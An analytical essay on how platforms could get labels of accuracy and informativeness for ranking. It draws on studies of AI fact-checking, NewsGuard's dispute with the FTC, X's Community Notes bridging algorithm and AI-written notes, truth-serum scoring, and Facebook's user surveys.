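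Studies of Grok test models on posts that people want checked. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed about 1.67 million requests to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025. Where both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated it true and the other false. In a later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok-3 matched a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers matched each other. By this test, a model could replace one fact-checker about as well as another fact-checker could, but both disagree with fact-checkers too often to be a very dependable source of labels.

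New claims are harder, and ranking systems need the most help with them. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. Some models misidentified footage from elsewhere as coming from Iran or Israel, and AI-generated political banners as real.

Models can also rate whole sources. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 the home-page text of 2,302 news sites. The models rated as unreliable 85–97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. GPT-4o mini also rated a third of the reliable sites unreliable, and all three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites. When asked which words on the page had determined their ratings, the models often picked "Trump" for unreliable sites. As in TruthSeeker2023, the subject of the text may have served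 as a proxy for its reliability. These were small or older models, and newer ones may rely less on such cues.

*Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings of news outlets and those of human experts. This is within the range that Lin and colleagues found between sets of expert ratings. But a model's training data may include the experts' ratings, or the model may look up their verdicts when it answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) analysed a year of replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking service. Where Grok repeats a fact-checker's findings, its replies don't independently confirm them.

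If a model and its labels share a source, they will also share errors. In September 2020 PolitiFact rejected a claim that the Covid virus was man-made, relying partly on researchers who said that nobody could have manipulated it. In May 2021 it withdrew the article because that view had become "more widely disputed", according to the notice quoted in Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers*. A model trained on the news of 2020 would probably have agreed with the original verdict, and a researcher would have counted this as a success. The verdict may still turn out to be right, but the model's agreement would not have been further evidence for it.

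Disagreements between experts and AI judges are more informative. *NewsBench* had fact-checkers review more than 200 claims that experts had marked true but an AI judge called false. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, experts had marked as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Models could therefore help to clean up expert labels, but reviewing disagreements can't find claims that both the experts and the model got wrong.

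### When a rating has power

NewsGuard's ratings have had consequences well beyond research. The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded the company in 2018. Its analysts score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine weighted criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. They ask publishers for comment before releasing a rating. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* lists technology platforms, news aggregators and AI providers as users of the ratings.

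Advertisers use the ratings too, so a low score can cost a publisher money. They can't inspect every site themselves, because an average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. This roughly matches Lessin's prediction that publishers would conform to an official standard of trustworthiness. The changes may well be improvements, but a site can also gain points by naming its owners, without becoming any more accurate.

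In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Donald Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chairman in January 2025. On May 20, 2025 the FTC demanded almost every document that NewsGuard had produced or received since its founding, along with the names of its customers.

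That September, as a condition of a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, the FTC barred the merged company from using services that rate news for truthfulness or journalistic standards. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) notes that the FTC revised the order after Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low score, objected that the draft didn't cover NewsGuard. NewsGuard sued the FTC on February 6, 2026. The FTC closed its inquiry in April, after a settlement with advertising agencies.

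Ferguson argued that NewsGuard used advertising as a "chokepoint" for political ends. If competing agencies all agree to avoid the same publishers, those publishers have nowhere else to sell their advertising space, which is a normal concern of competition law. NewsGuard replied that its ratings are journalism, which the First Amendment would protect even if they were biased. It said that it had less than 0.1% of the market for such advertising tools, and that its legal costs had approached 30% of its revenue from the tools. A federal judge had already blocked a similar demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, because it was probably retaliation for the group's speech.

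NewsGuard seems to have the stronger argument. An agreement among agencies could be unlawful whatever rating they used, and the FTC could ban the agreement without stopping a company from consulting someone's opinion of the news. But it is reasonable to worry about one rating having too much influence. If every advertiser and platform relied on the same score, an unfair rating would hurt a publisher with all of them at once.

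The legal arguments don't settle whether the ratings are biased. NewsGuard points out that it scores Fox News above MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller above the liberal Daily Kos, but these pairs are hand-picked. Lin and colleagues' combined score, which leaves out NewsGuard's ratings, also ranks the Daily Caller above Daily Kos (0.47 to 0.41), but it ranks MSNBC above Fox News (0.59 to 0.53). An average gap between left and right wouldn't prove bias either, because one side's outlets might make more errors. A better test would be to have people of different politics check the facts in random articles from each outlet, with the outlets' names removed.

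Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began working with fact-checkers in December 2016. They reviewed viral posts, and Facebook limited the reach of those they debunked (Poynter, 2018). In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Meta argued that experts' biases affected which claims they chose to check. Fact-checkers replied that they had never removed a post and that Meta had decided what happened after a verdict.

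Meta was right that the choice of claims matters, because a fact-checker could be accurate every time and still mostly check one party. This is a reason to change how claims are chosen, perhaps by drawing some at random from the most-viewed posts, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were wrong. Meta instead turned to X's approach, Community Notes, in which users write corrections and rate each other's.

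## Can people who disagree with each other supply the labels?

A crowd drawn from both parties is harder to accuse of bias than a team of professional fact-checkers, and it can cover far more posts. But most social media users have no training in checking claims, and many want their own side to win.

### Small crowds against fact-checkers

Averaging many untrained judgements can cancel out individual mistakes. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 207 news articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. Separately, 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

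The three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. When laypeople could see who had published an article, the average rating from eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average from 22 had a correlation of 0.66. This comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them. If the three fact-checkers' ratings varied equally, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies about 0.57 with a typical individual. That is slightly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers, but still impressive for people who did no research.

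A crowd of 26 people rated a true article higher than one that wasn't true about 86% of the time. The rate was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and below 80% for the rest, which made up about half of the sample. Crowds therefore seem to struggle with the same exaggerations and half-truths as experts.

Allen and colleagues assigned articles to these laypeople at random, so partisans couldn't all choose the same story to vote down, as they can on a social media platform.

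### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter began testing Community Notes in the United States in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes under posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful", so a large enough group of like-minded volunteers could meet the threshold by themselves.

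In February 2022 Twitter switched to bridging, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- **μ** is the general tendency of all users to rate notes as helpful.
- **i_u** is this user's leniency compared with other users.
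- **f_u** is the user's viewpoint, expressed as a position on a line with zero in the middle.
- **f_n** is the note's position on the same line.
- **i_n** is how helpful users find the note once the other terms have explained as much as they can.

The product f_u · f_n is positive when the user and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once. Twitter displayed a note to everyone if its i_n was at least 0.40, and X still uses roughly this threshold.

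Suppose that μ is 0.3 and that two equally lenient users (i_u = 0) have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If the first rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the model has to satisfy

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.2, and f_n is then 0.5. In the model, viewpoint accounts for most of the first user's approval, and the note stays hidden. If both users rate a note 1, f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.7, so the note appears.

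If eight more users at +1 all rate the divisive note 1, nine out of ten users approve of it, enough to have passed the old 84% rule. But the same values still fit every rating exactly, so i_n stays at 0.2.

If only users at +1 have rated a note, any i_n and f_n that add up to 0.7 fit equally well. The real system selects one pair by regularisation, a penalty on large values that is five times as heavy for i_n as for f_n. Here it would give f_n about 0.58 and i_n only about 0.12, so the note stays hidden until somebody on the other side approves. The penalty also pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings. Wojcik and colleagues chose this penalty because they considered displaying a bad note worse than missing a good one.

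The system separates left from right without being given anyone's political affiliation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) report in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the line, and about 95% of notes on Democrats' posts on the other. In all 13 countries they studied, the line matched the main political divide.

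### A false claim that no note corrected

The i_n score measures how helpful raters on both sides find a note, not how accurate the note is. A note that repeats a mistake both sides believe could score 0.7, while a true note that one side rejects scores 0.2.

*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example from the June 2026 primary. On the second night of counting, the Associated Press's automatic feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. Sixty seconds later it added the votes for another group, which included Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. But someone had taken a screenshot between the updates, and posts claiming that Pratt had won none of 24,000 votes spread widely as evidence of fraud.

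The county's published results contradicted the claim, and so did the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles. DiResta found 29 posts that made the claim, with about 25 million views in total, and 60 notes written on them. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, but X displayed none of the 60. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, so the problem was disagreement among the raters.

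This case was easy for a fact-checker because anyone could look up the count, but hard for Community Notes because many people on one side wanted to believe the rumour. DiResta argues that such a group effectively has a veto over a basic correction. The same veto stops a partisan majority from putting false notes under its opponents' posts, so X couldn't simply remove it.

### What displayed notes achieve

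The notes that appear seem to be accurate, at least on vaccines. Researchers at the University of California San Diego took a random sample of 205 notes about Covid vaccination, and their reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist (CIDRAP, *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*). *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024), from the news digest of the pathology society ASCP, reports that the reviewers found 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. How much the algorithm contributed to this accuracy depends on how accurate the hidden notes were. If 95% of those were also accurate, bridging was mostly choosing among accurate notes.

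Notes also change what readers believe. In April 2022 Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users and showed a random group potentially misleading tweets with notes attached. These users were about 26% less likely to agree with a tweet's main claim than users who saw the tweet alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

An earlier round of the survey seemed to show that bridging picks more informative notes than a supermajority vote. Notes chosen by bridging reduced agreement with misleading claims by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by supermajority. But Twitter used this round to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a test is usually partly due to chance. The April round tested only notes that the bridging algorithm had scored highly, so it couldn't repeat the comparison with supermajority voting. It also included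 some notes that scored too low for public display, which may explain part of the drop from 41% to 26%.

The result depended on the wording of the question. When Wojcik and colleagues asked whether the tweet was accurate, instead of whether people agreed with its claim, they found no significant effect. They suspect that some readers accept the correction but still call the tweet accurate because they think it points to a larger truth. A platform that measured belief accuracy by asking people whether posts are accurate could therefore miss a real improvement.

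*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how notes affect the spread of posts. The study tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a displayed note. It compared each post with a displayed note to a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes had stayed hidden, with weights chosen so that engagement matched until the note appeared.

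| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The first column is much larger because notes arrive late. The two repost figures imply that about three-quarters of reposts happened before the note appeared. The method can't fully rule out that posts with obvious errors both get notes and lose momentum sooner. But in Twitter's own randomised test, people who could see notes were also 25–34% less likely to like or repost the tweets.

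### Most notes never appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed the 1.9 million notes that volunteers had written by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X displayed 11.97%. Raters agreed that another 2.81% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85.22% never got a clear result. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X displayed a lower share, 7.9%, probably because it counts all notes, including those that have hardly any ratings or defend the post.

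The share of English-language notes that are published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, according to Chopra (2025) in *More than 90% of X’s Community Notes are never published*. This may discourage volunteers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) compares writers whose notes narrowly passed the threshold for display with those whose notes narrowly failed, and finds that having a note displayed leads people to write more.

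Half of the notes that X displayed in early 2025 appeared within about 15 hours of the post. Chopra reports an average delay of 14 days for the same year, which is compatible with this if a few notes appeared extremely late. A delay of 15 hours is still slow for X, where a post typically gets half of its reposts in about six hours.

Some notes also disappear after being displayed, because X keeps updating their scores as new ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later disappeared. Once a note was public, people who usually agreed with its author tended to support it, while people who usually disagreed tended to vote it down. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

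Notes about elections are less likely to appear in the first place. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared them with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Hardly anyone has a political reason to defend a fake cryptocurrency offer.

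Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the design moderates polarising content too little. The table alone doesn't prove this, because election notes may be worse than others, and some are probably arguments with a candidate rather than corrections. A count of the accurate notes that stayed hidden would be stronger evidence. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that X failed to display 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation. Together with the Los Angeles case, this suggests that bridging hides many good corrections.

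There is another obstacle besides political disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 213 million ratings, adding a second line on which each user and note has a position. They interpret this line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided users politically, X displayed 71.5% of those that also barely divided them on trust, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on trust.

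Adding the second line wouldn't help these notes by itself, because their i_n is low in both versions of the model. It would show that people at one end of that line strongly support them. X would then have to decide whether a note about vaccines needs approval from people who distrust health agencies.

For a platform that wants training labels, missing notes are a bigger problem than wrong ones. Displayed notes would give a model many examples of scams and few of election rumours. If engineers treated every post without a note as accurate, they would train the model to accept the false claim in the Los Angeles posts that Pratt had won no votes.

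### Raters who know the rules

Changing how a system counts ratings can change how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared volunteers' behaviour in the eight months before bridging replaced majority rule with their behaviour in the seven months after. Volunteers rejected each other's notes more often after the change, but less strictly along a single divide. "Antagonism", the share of interactions that were negative, rose from 0.320 to 0.390, while "alignment", a measure of how cleanly volunteers split into two opposing camps, fell from 0.740 to 0.649.

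Bertani and colleagues suggest that antagonism rose because volunteers must build up a good rating record before they can write notes, and finding a flaw in a note takes less work than confirming its sources. The timing doesn't fit well, because *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) dates that rule to September 2022, the last month of Bertani and colleagues' data. It's also unclear whether the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators scored 160 of them and rated those from after the change higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

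Alimohammadi and colleagues studied the September rule. Volunteers gain points when their rating matches a note's eventual status and lose points when it doesn't. After the rule came in, users in the smaller camp moved towards the middle, and their average distance from zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41. The camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Alimohammadi and colleagues think these users had started to predict the outcome instead of giving their own opinion.

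Both studies found that ratings became less polarised, but one treats this mainly as a success and the other as a loss of independent information. The ratings can't show whether someone became more open-minded or only learned which rating to give. Volunteers who joined before the September rule shifted a little more than newcomers, which supports the conformity explanation. However, Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, so the rule wasn't the only change.

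Conformity would weaken the case for bridging, because approval from both camps is good evidence about a note when each camp has judged it separately. If raters in one camp are guessing what the other camp will say, their approval adds very little.

A dishonest group could also fake the agreement. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that a coordinated group could in principle push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. They tested only the core model, without X's other checks, and their result doesn't show how often anyone did this. They have since added defences against it. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, also found in simulations that the algorithm was very sensitive to biased raters and that it suppressed a substantial share of helpful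 notes.

### Notes written by AI

X has let people submit AI-written notes since July 2025, though human volunteers still rate them. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, covers September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those displayed. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

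This comparison exaggerates the difference in quality. About 18% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and X doesn't show such notes to the public. Leaving them out raises the human figure to about 11%. AI writers also can't choose freely among posts, because X offers them only those that enough users have flagged.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares AI and human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker built an AI writer that searched the web and X for evidence, and ran it on the live platform for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same posts. X displayed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI ones. The human rate was about twice the rate for human notes in general, so much of the AI advantage in the R Street figures may come from which posts the AI accounts worked on.

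But the AI notes were also at a disadvantage, because they usually arrived after the human notes and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The regularisation penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

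Individual users also rated the AI notes higher than human notes, and were more likely to describe them as neutral and well sourced. The size of the difference in ratings varied with users' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, after statistical adjustment, neutral and left-leaning users rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher, while right-leaning users rated them only about 0.01 higher.

The share of notes written by AI has grown quickly. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, said the growing number of displayed AI notes shows that people value them.

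More good notes would help with coverage, and an AI writer keeps producing them even when its work stays hidden. But a system that was meant to draw on many people's knowledge now depends heavily on what a few operators have set their software to look for. If several of these accounts use similar models, they may also make the same mistakes. In the Los Angeles case, X's own AI tool made the mistake of confirming that the screenshot of Pratt's missing votes was genuine without checking the claim itself. Raters didn't approve that note, and the tool later corrected it.

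AI writers also still need original reporting by others. The R Street study found that they often cited Reuters, the BBC and fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact. If a platform stopped paying fact-checkers because it had AI notes, the quality of those notes could fall.

### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

X rewards raters for matching the final result because it has no list of correct answers to mark them against. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honest answers in this situation without rewarding conformity. It works in three steps:

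1. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer.
2. The organiser compares the actual share for each answer with the share that the group predicted.
3. People earn more if their answer was more common than the group predicted, and they also earn something for predicting accurately.

Suppose a group is asked whether an article was informative. The group predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. "Yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about +0.47, and "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. "Yes" scores higher, even though only a minority chose it, because it was more common than the group predicted.

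The method rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who found the article informative will usually expect more people to find it informative than someone who found it useless will. They should therefore expect the group, which includes many people who found it useless, to underestimate how common their view is. Prelec proves that a truthful answer gives the best expected score even for someone who believes they are in the minority. Under X's rule, the same person would do better to guess what the majority will say.

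The proof requires a large group whose members reason correctly from the same starting assumptions about how opinions are distributed. It also requires everyone else to answer honestly. *Collective Revelation* describes a further assumption, that people form their opinions through independent random events, as if each tossed a coin to decide whether they prefer red wine or white.

This is reasonable for taste in wine, but much less so for news, where thousands of people form an opinion from the same post. If everyone had seen only the screenshot from Los Angeles, they would honestly answer that Pratt had received no votes. The truth serum tests only sincerity, so its scoring would give them no reason to change a sincere but wrong answer. All their answers together would contain no more evidence than the one screenshot.

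Prelec and others later adapted the idea to look for correct answers as well as honest ones. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* describes their "surprisingly popular" method, which selects whichever answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes. Most of them assume nearly everyone agrees. The 35% who know it isn't also know the mistake is common, so they too expect many people to say yes. If the group predicts that 80% will say yes, "no" is more common than predicted, and the method correctly selects it.

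This method works when the people who know the truth also know that others are mistaken, but believers in a conspiracy theory also think they know a truth that others have missed. Suppose 30% of people believe a false story about a stolen election, and they think only 10% of people believe it. Even if everyone else correctly predicts 30%, the average prediction is 24%. The false story is then more popular than predicted, so the method would select it as the truth.

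## Can users say which items inform them?

A platform can also ask readers whether an item informed them, without assessing whether it is true. Facebook began using such responses to rank items in August 2016, and it remains the clearest case of a large platform trying to optimise for informativeness.

Facebook was already surveying tens of thousands of people a day about their feeds. When it asked people why they had rated a story highly, one of the most common reasons was that the story made them feel informed about the world. Facebook therefore asked people to rate stories from 1 ("really not informative") to 5 ("really informative"). It trained a model on these ratings and combined the model's predictions with signs of personal relevance, such as each user's clicks (Xu, Lada and Kant, *Showing You More Personally Informative Stories*). Lada writes that the team researched several approaches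 and found that asking people directly worked best.

Users decided for themselves what "informative" meant, so a recipe, a film review or a story about a favourite celebrity could count as much as a report on a current event. This fitted the company's statement two months earlier that it was "not in the business of picking which issues the world should read about". Facebook expected most publishers to see no significant change in traffic, which suggests that the new ranking term had a fairly small weight.

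### From a few answers to a score for every item

Hardly any views of an item come with a survey answer, so the platform has to predict the rest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for short videos:

1. The system picks viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the user has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?"
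2. Some kinds of people answer more often than others, so engineers reweight the answers to correct for this.
3. They reduce the five-point scale to two values, in effect yes and no.
4. They train a small model to predict which of the two a user would give. Many of its inputs are predictions that the main ranking model already makes for every video, such as the chance of a like.
5. The small model can then estimate the chance of a "yes" for any user and any video, including videos that nobody has rated.
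6. The value model uses this estimate as one more input.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, give a formula for the last step in a similar system at Meta. If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, the video's score changes by

+α if p > 0.76

−β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38

and stays the same in between, where the model isn't confident enough. If α were 0.05 and β were 0.5, a video with a p of 0.80 would gain 0.05 and one with a p of 0.30 would lose 0.04.

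Because so many of the inputs are engagement predictions, the survey score is largely a new way of weighting engagement. The model might learn that people who watch to the end and follow the author usually say yes, while people who leave an angry comment usually say no. But if a true post and a false one draw the same reactions from the same people, the model will probably give them similar scores.

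### How good are the predictions?

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used item-level surveys. One reported that its predictions of users' answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, though it could do better in some cases.

A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in answers. Such predictions are still of some use for ranking, because a feed picks from hundreds of candidates. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the top 10% of items by prediction would be rated about 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.75 for perfect predictions. A user would rate one of these items above a randomly chosen item about 60% of the time. Some of the error comes from the answers, since a person may rate the same item differently on another day.

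Meta's previous rule for guessing users' interests in short videos was right 59.5% of the time, and the survey model was right 71.5% of the time. Users agreed about 48.3% of the videos that the old rule picked as good matches and 63.2% of those that the survey model picked. The old rule found 45.4% of all the good matches, and the survey model found 66.1%. These figures imply that users considered about 39% of the videos a good match, so always guessing "no" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

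In a test with more than 10 million users, the survey model increased high ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.8%. The survey asked about interests, so this shows that a platform can give people more of what they say they like. Predicting what informs them may be harder. Several platforms at the workshop had found that one model worked better on some subjects than on others (the example was cats and politics), so a model could predict well on average but poorly for political news.

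### What the wording changes

Answers also depend on the question's wording. Several workshop participants had seen answers change a good deal when a survey asked whether a post would anger other people instead of whether it angered the user, or whether the post was good for the world instead of whether the user liked it.

Several also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Many items that are "worth your time" are nothing special. YouTube dealt with this by using a scale with one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding". Facebook's 2016 model learned from stories that people rated either "informative" or "really informative". If most stories got one of those two ratings, the model would have had little information to distinguish an excellent report from an adequate one.

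### Worth your time

*Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) reports that Facebook started using "worth your time" surveys to rank links in May 2019 and extended them to photos and videos that August. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added the predicted survey answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

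This is the best public evidence that surveying users can reduce views of false content, but it comes from a single short test, which Cunningham and colleagues report in one sentence from a leaked document. They don't mention what happened to other political posts. If views of all political content also fell by 12%, the share that was misinformation wouldn't have changed. The result also doesn't mean that users recognised the falsehoods. They may have found quarrelsome posts a waste of time, and those posts may have been false more often.

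The result also seems to conflict with what Cunningham, a former Facebook data scientist, wrote in 2023. In Cunningham's experience, answers to most such questions closely follow engagement and often correlate negatively with objective measures of quality, and people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Yet the workshop paper, which Cunningham co-wrote, says that survey answers typically correlate positively with quality.

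Both could be true. Several platforms tested different wordings and kept the questions that matched their existing quality measures, so those questions would look better than the average one they tried. A survey could also reward misinformation and still improve a feed, if the engagement terms it displaces reward misinformation more.

### Good or bad for the world

Facebook also asked people whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, got more "bad" answers and fewer "good" ones than average. This may partly be because a viral post reaches many people outside its intended audience, but some employees found the result alarming, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020).

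Facebook's engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. In an internal summary, the team called the results good apart from the drop in sessions, which they gave as their reason for trying something else. In a second version, they demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

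A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but the summary shows that in this case a drop in sessions was enough for the company to send back a working version for revision. It's hard to say how unreasonable this was without knowing the size of the drop. A 0.1% drop would be a small loss to accept for a better feed, while a 5% drop would be very large for any ranking change.

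The content people call "bad for the world" overlaps with misinformation but is much broader. *What on social media is bad for the world?*, a Psychology of Technology Institute survey of American adults up to February 2024, found that about a third said they had recently come across such content. About 23% of adults thought something they had seen would misinform or mislead people, and 21% thought it would increase hate, fear or anger between groups. The 23% includes only people who noticed that a post was misleading. Someone who believed the same post would have had no reason to report it, and might have called it good for the world.

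### Feeling informed and being informed

Suppose burglaries in a town rose by 10% last year. One resident thinks they rose by 50%, reads an accurate report and adopts the right figure. Another already has the right figure, but reads a confident false report that burglaries rose by 50% and believes it. Both have changed their estimates by 40 percentage points. Both think they have learned something new and specific about their town, and both could honestly give the story a 5. A third resident, who knew the right figure and reads the accurate report, might give it a 2 because they learned nothing new from it.

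A survey may measure how much a story changed readers' minds, but not whether it moved them closer to the truth. Readers could judge that only if they already knew the correct answer, in which case they wouldn't have needed the story to inform them.

A confident falsehood can also have most of the features that people associate with being informed. Xu and colleagues found that people generally considered stories informative if they related to their interests, started broader discussions and contained news about the world. The false claim that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in Los Angeles would have met all three conditions for many of his supporters. Facebook later tested a question about whether posts were "inspiring", and told The Verge that people used the word for, among other things, information that changes their thinking (Rappler), which could include a conspiracy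 theory.

There is some evidence on how well people judge such things. Cunningham's remark about misinformation comes from direct experience of these surveys, but no published figures support it. The small, politically balanced groups that Allen and colleagues studied came close to fact-checkers' ratings, but they were rating accuracy, and averaging removed some of their individual errors. In a feed survey, one person reports how an item seemed to them, and the model then personalises the result, which would tend to preserve errors that like-minded users share.

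A field experiment on Facebook suggests that part of the problem is a lack of information. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) prompted users to choose their news sources actively, which made the news they followed less partisan. Also giving them information about the outlets made that news substantially more reliable. People seem willing to pick more reliable sources when told which ones those are, but a question such as "Was this informative?" doesn't give them that information.

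What people want from a feed can also differ from what would inform them. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, reported that more and more users were telling Facebook they saw too much politics. The company later reduced news and political content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) cites research showing that exposure to news increases knowledge and reduces misperceptions. Facebook may therefore have done what its users asked and left them less well informed. That might still be the right decision, since people are entitled to choose photos of their friends over the news.

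### Are surveys still better than clicks?

Even imperfect surveys can improve on clicks. A platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas most likes and comments come from a small share of users. Random sampling also makes it harder for a group to rig the answers. Surveys also let people say that they regret clicking on something. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

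In 2022, Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as users pressing the X to hide a post, and used it in ranking. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and their ratings of whether posts helped them understand political issues rose by 3.9%. "Viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Cunningham reports that a prompt asking users whether they wanted to see more posts like the one shown also seemed to raise retention and many objective measures of quality.

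Surveys are most reliable when users can see everything they are judging. Users know whether a joke was funny, whether a headline oversold the article, and whether they were tired of the subject. Surveys can therefore reliably detect boredom, irritation and disappointment, and a feed with less clickbait would be an improvement. They can also detect falsehoods that users already recognise.

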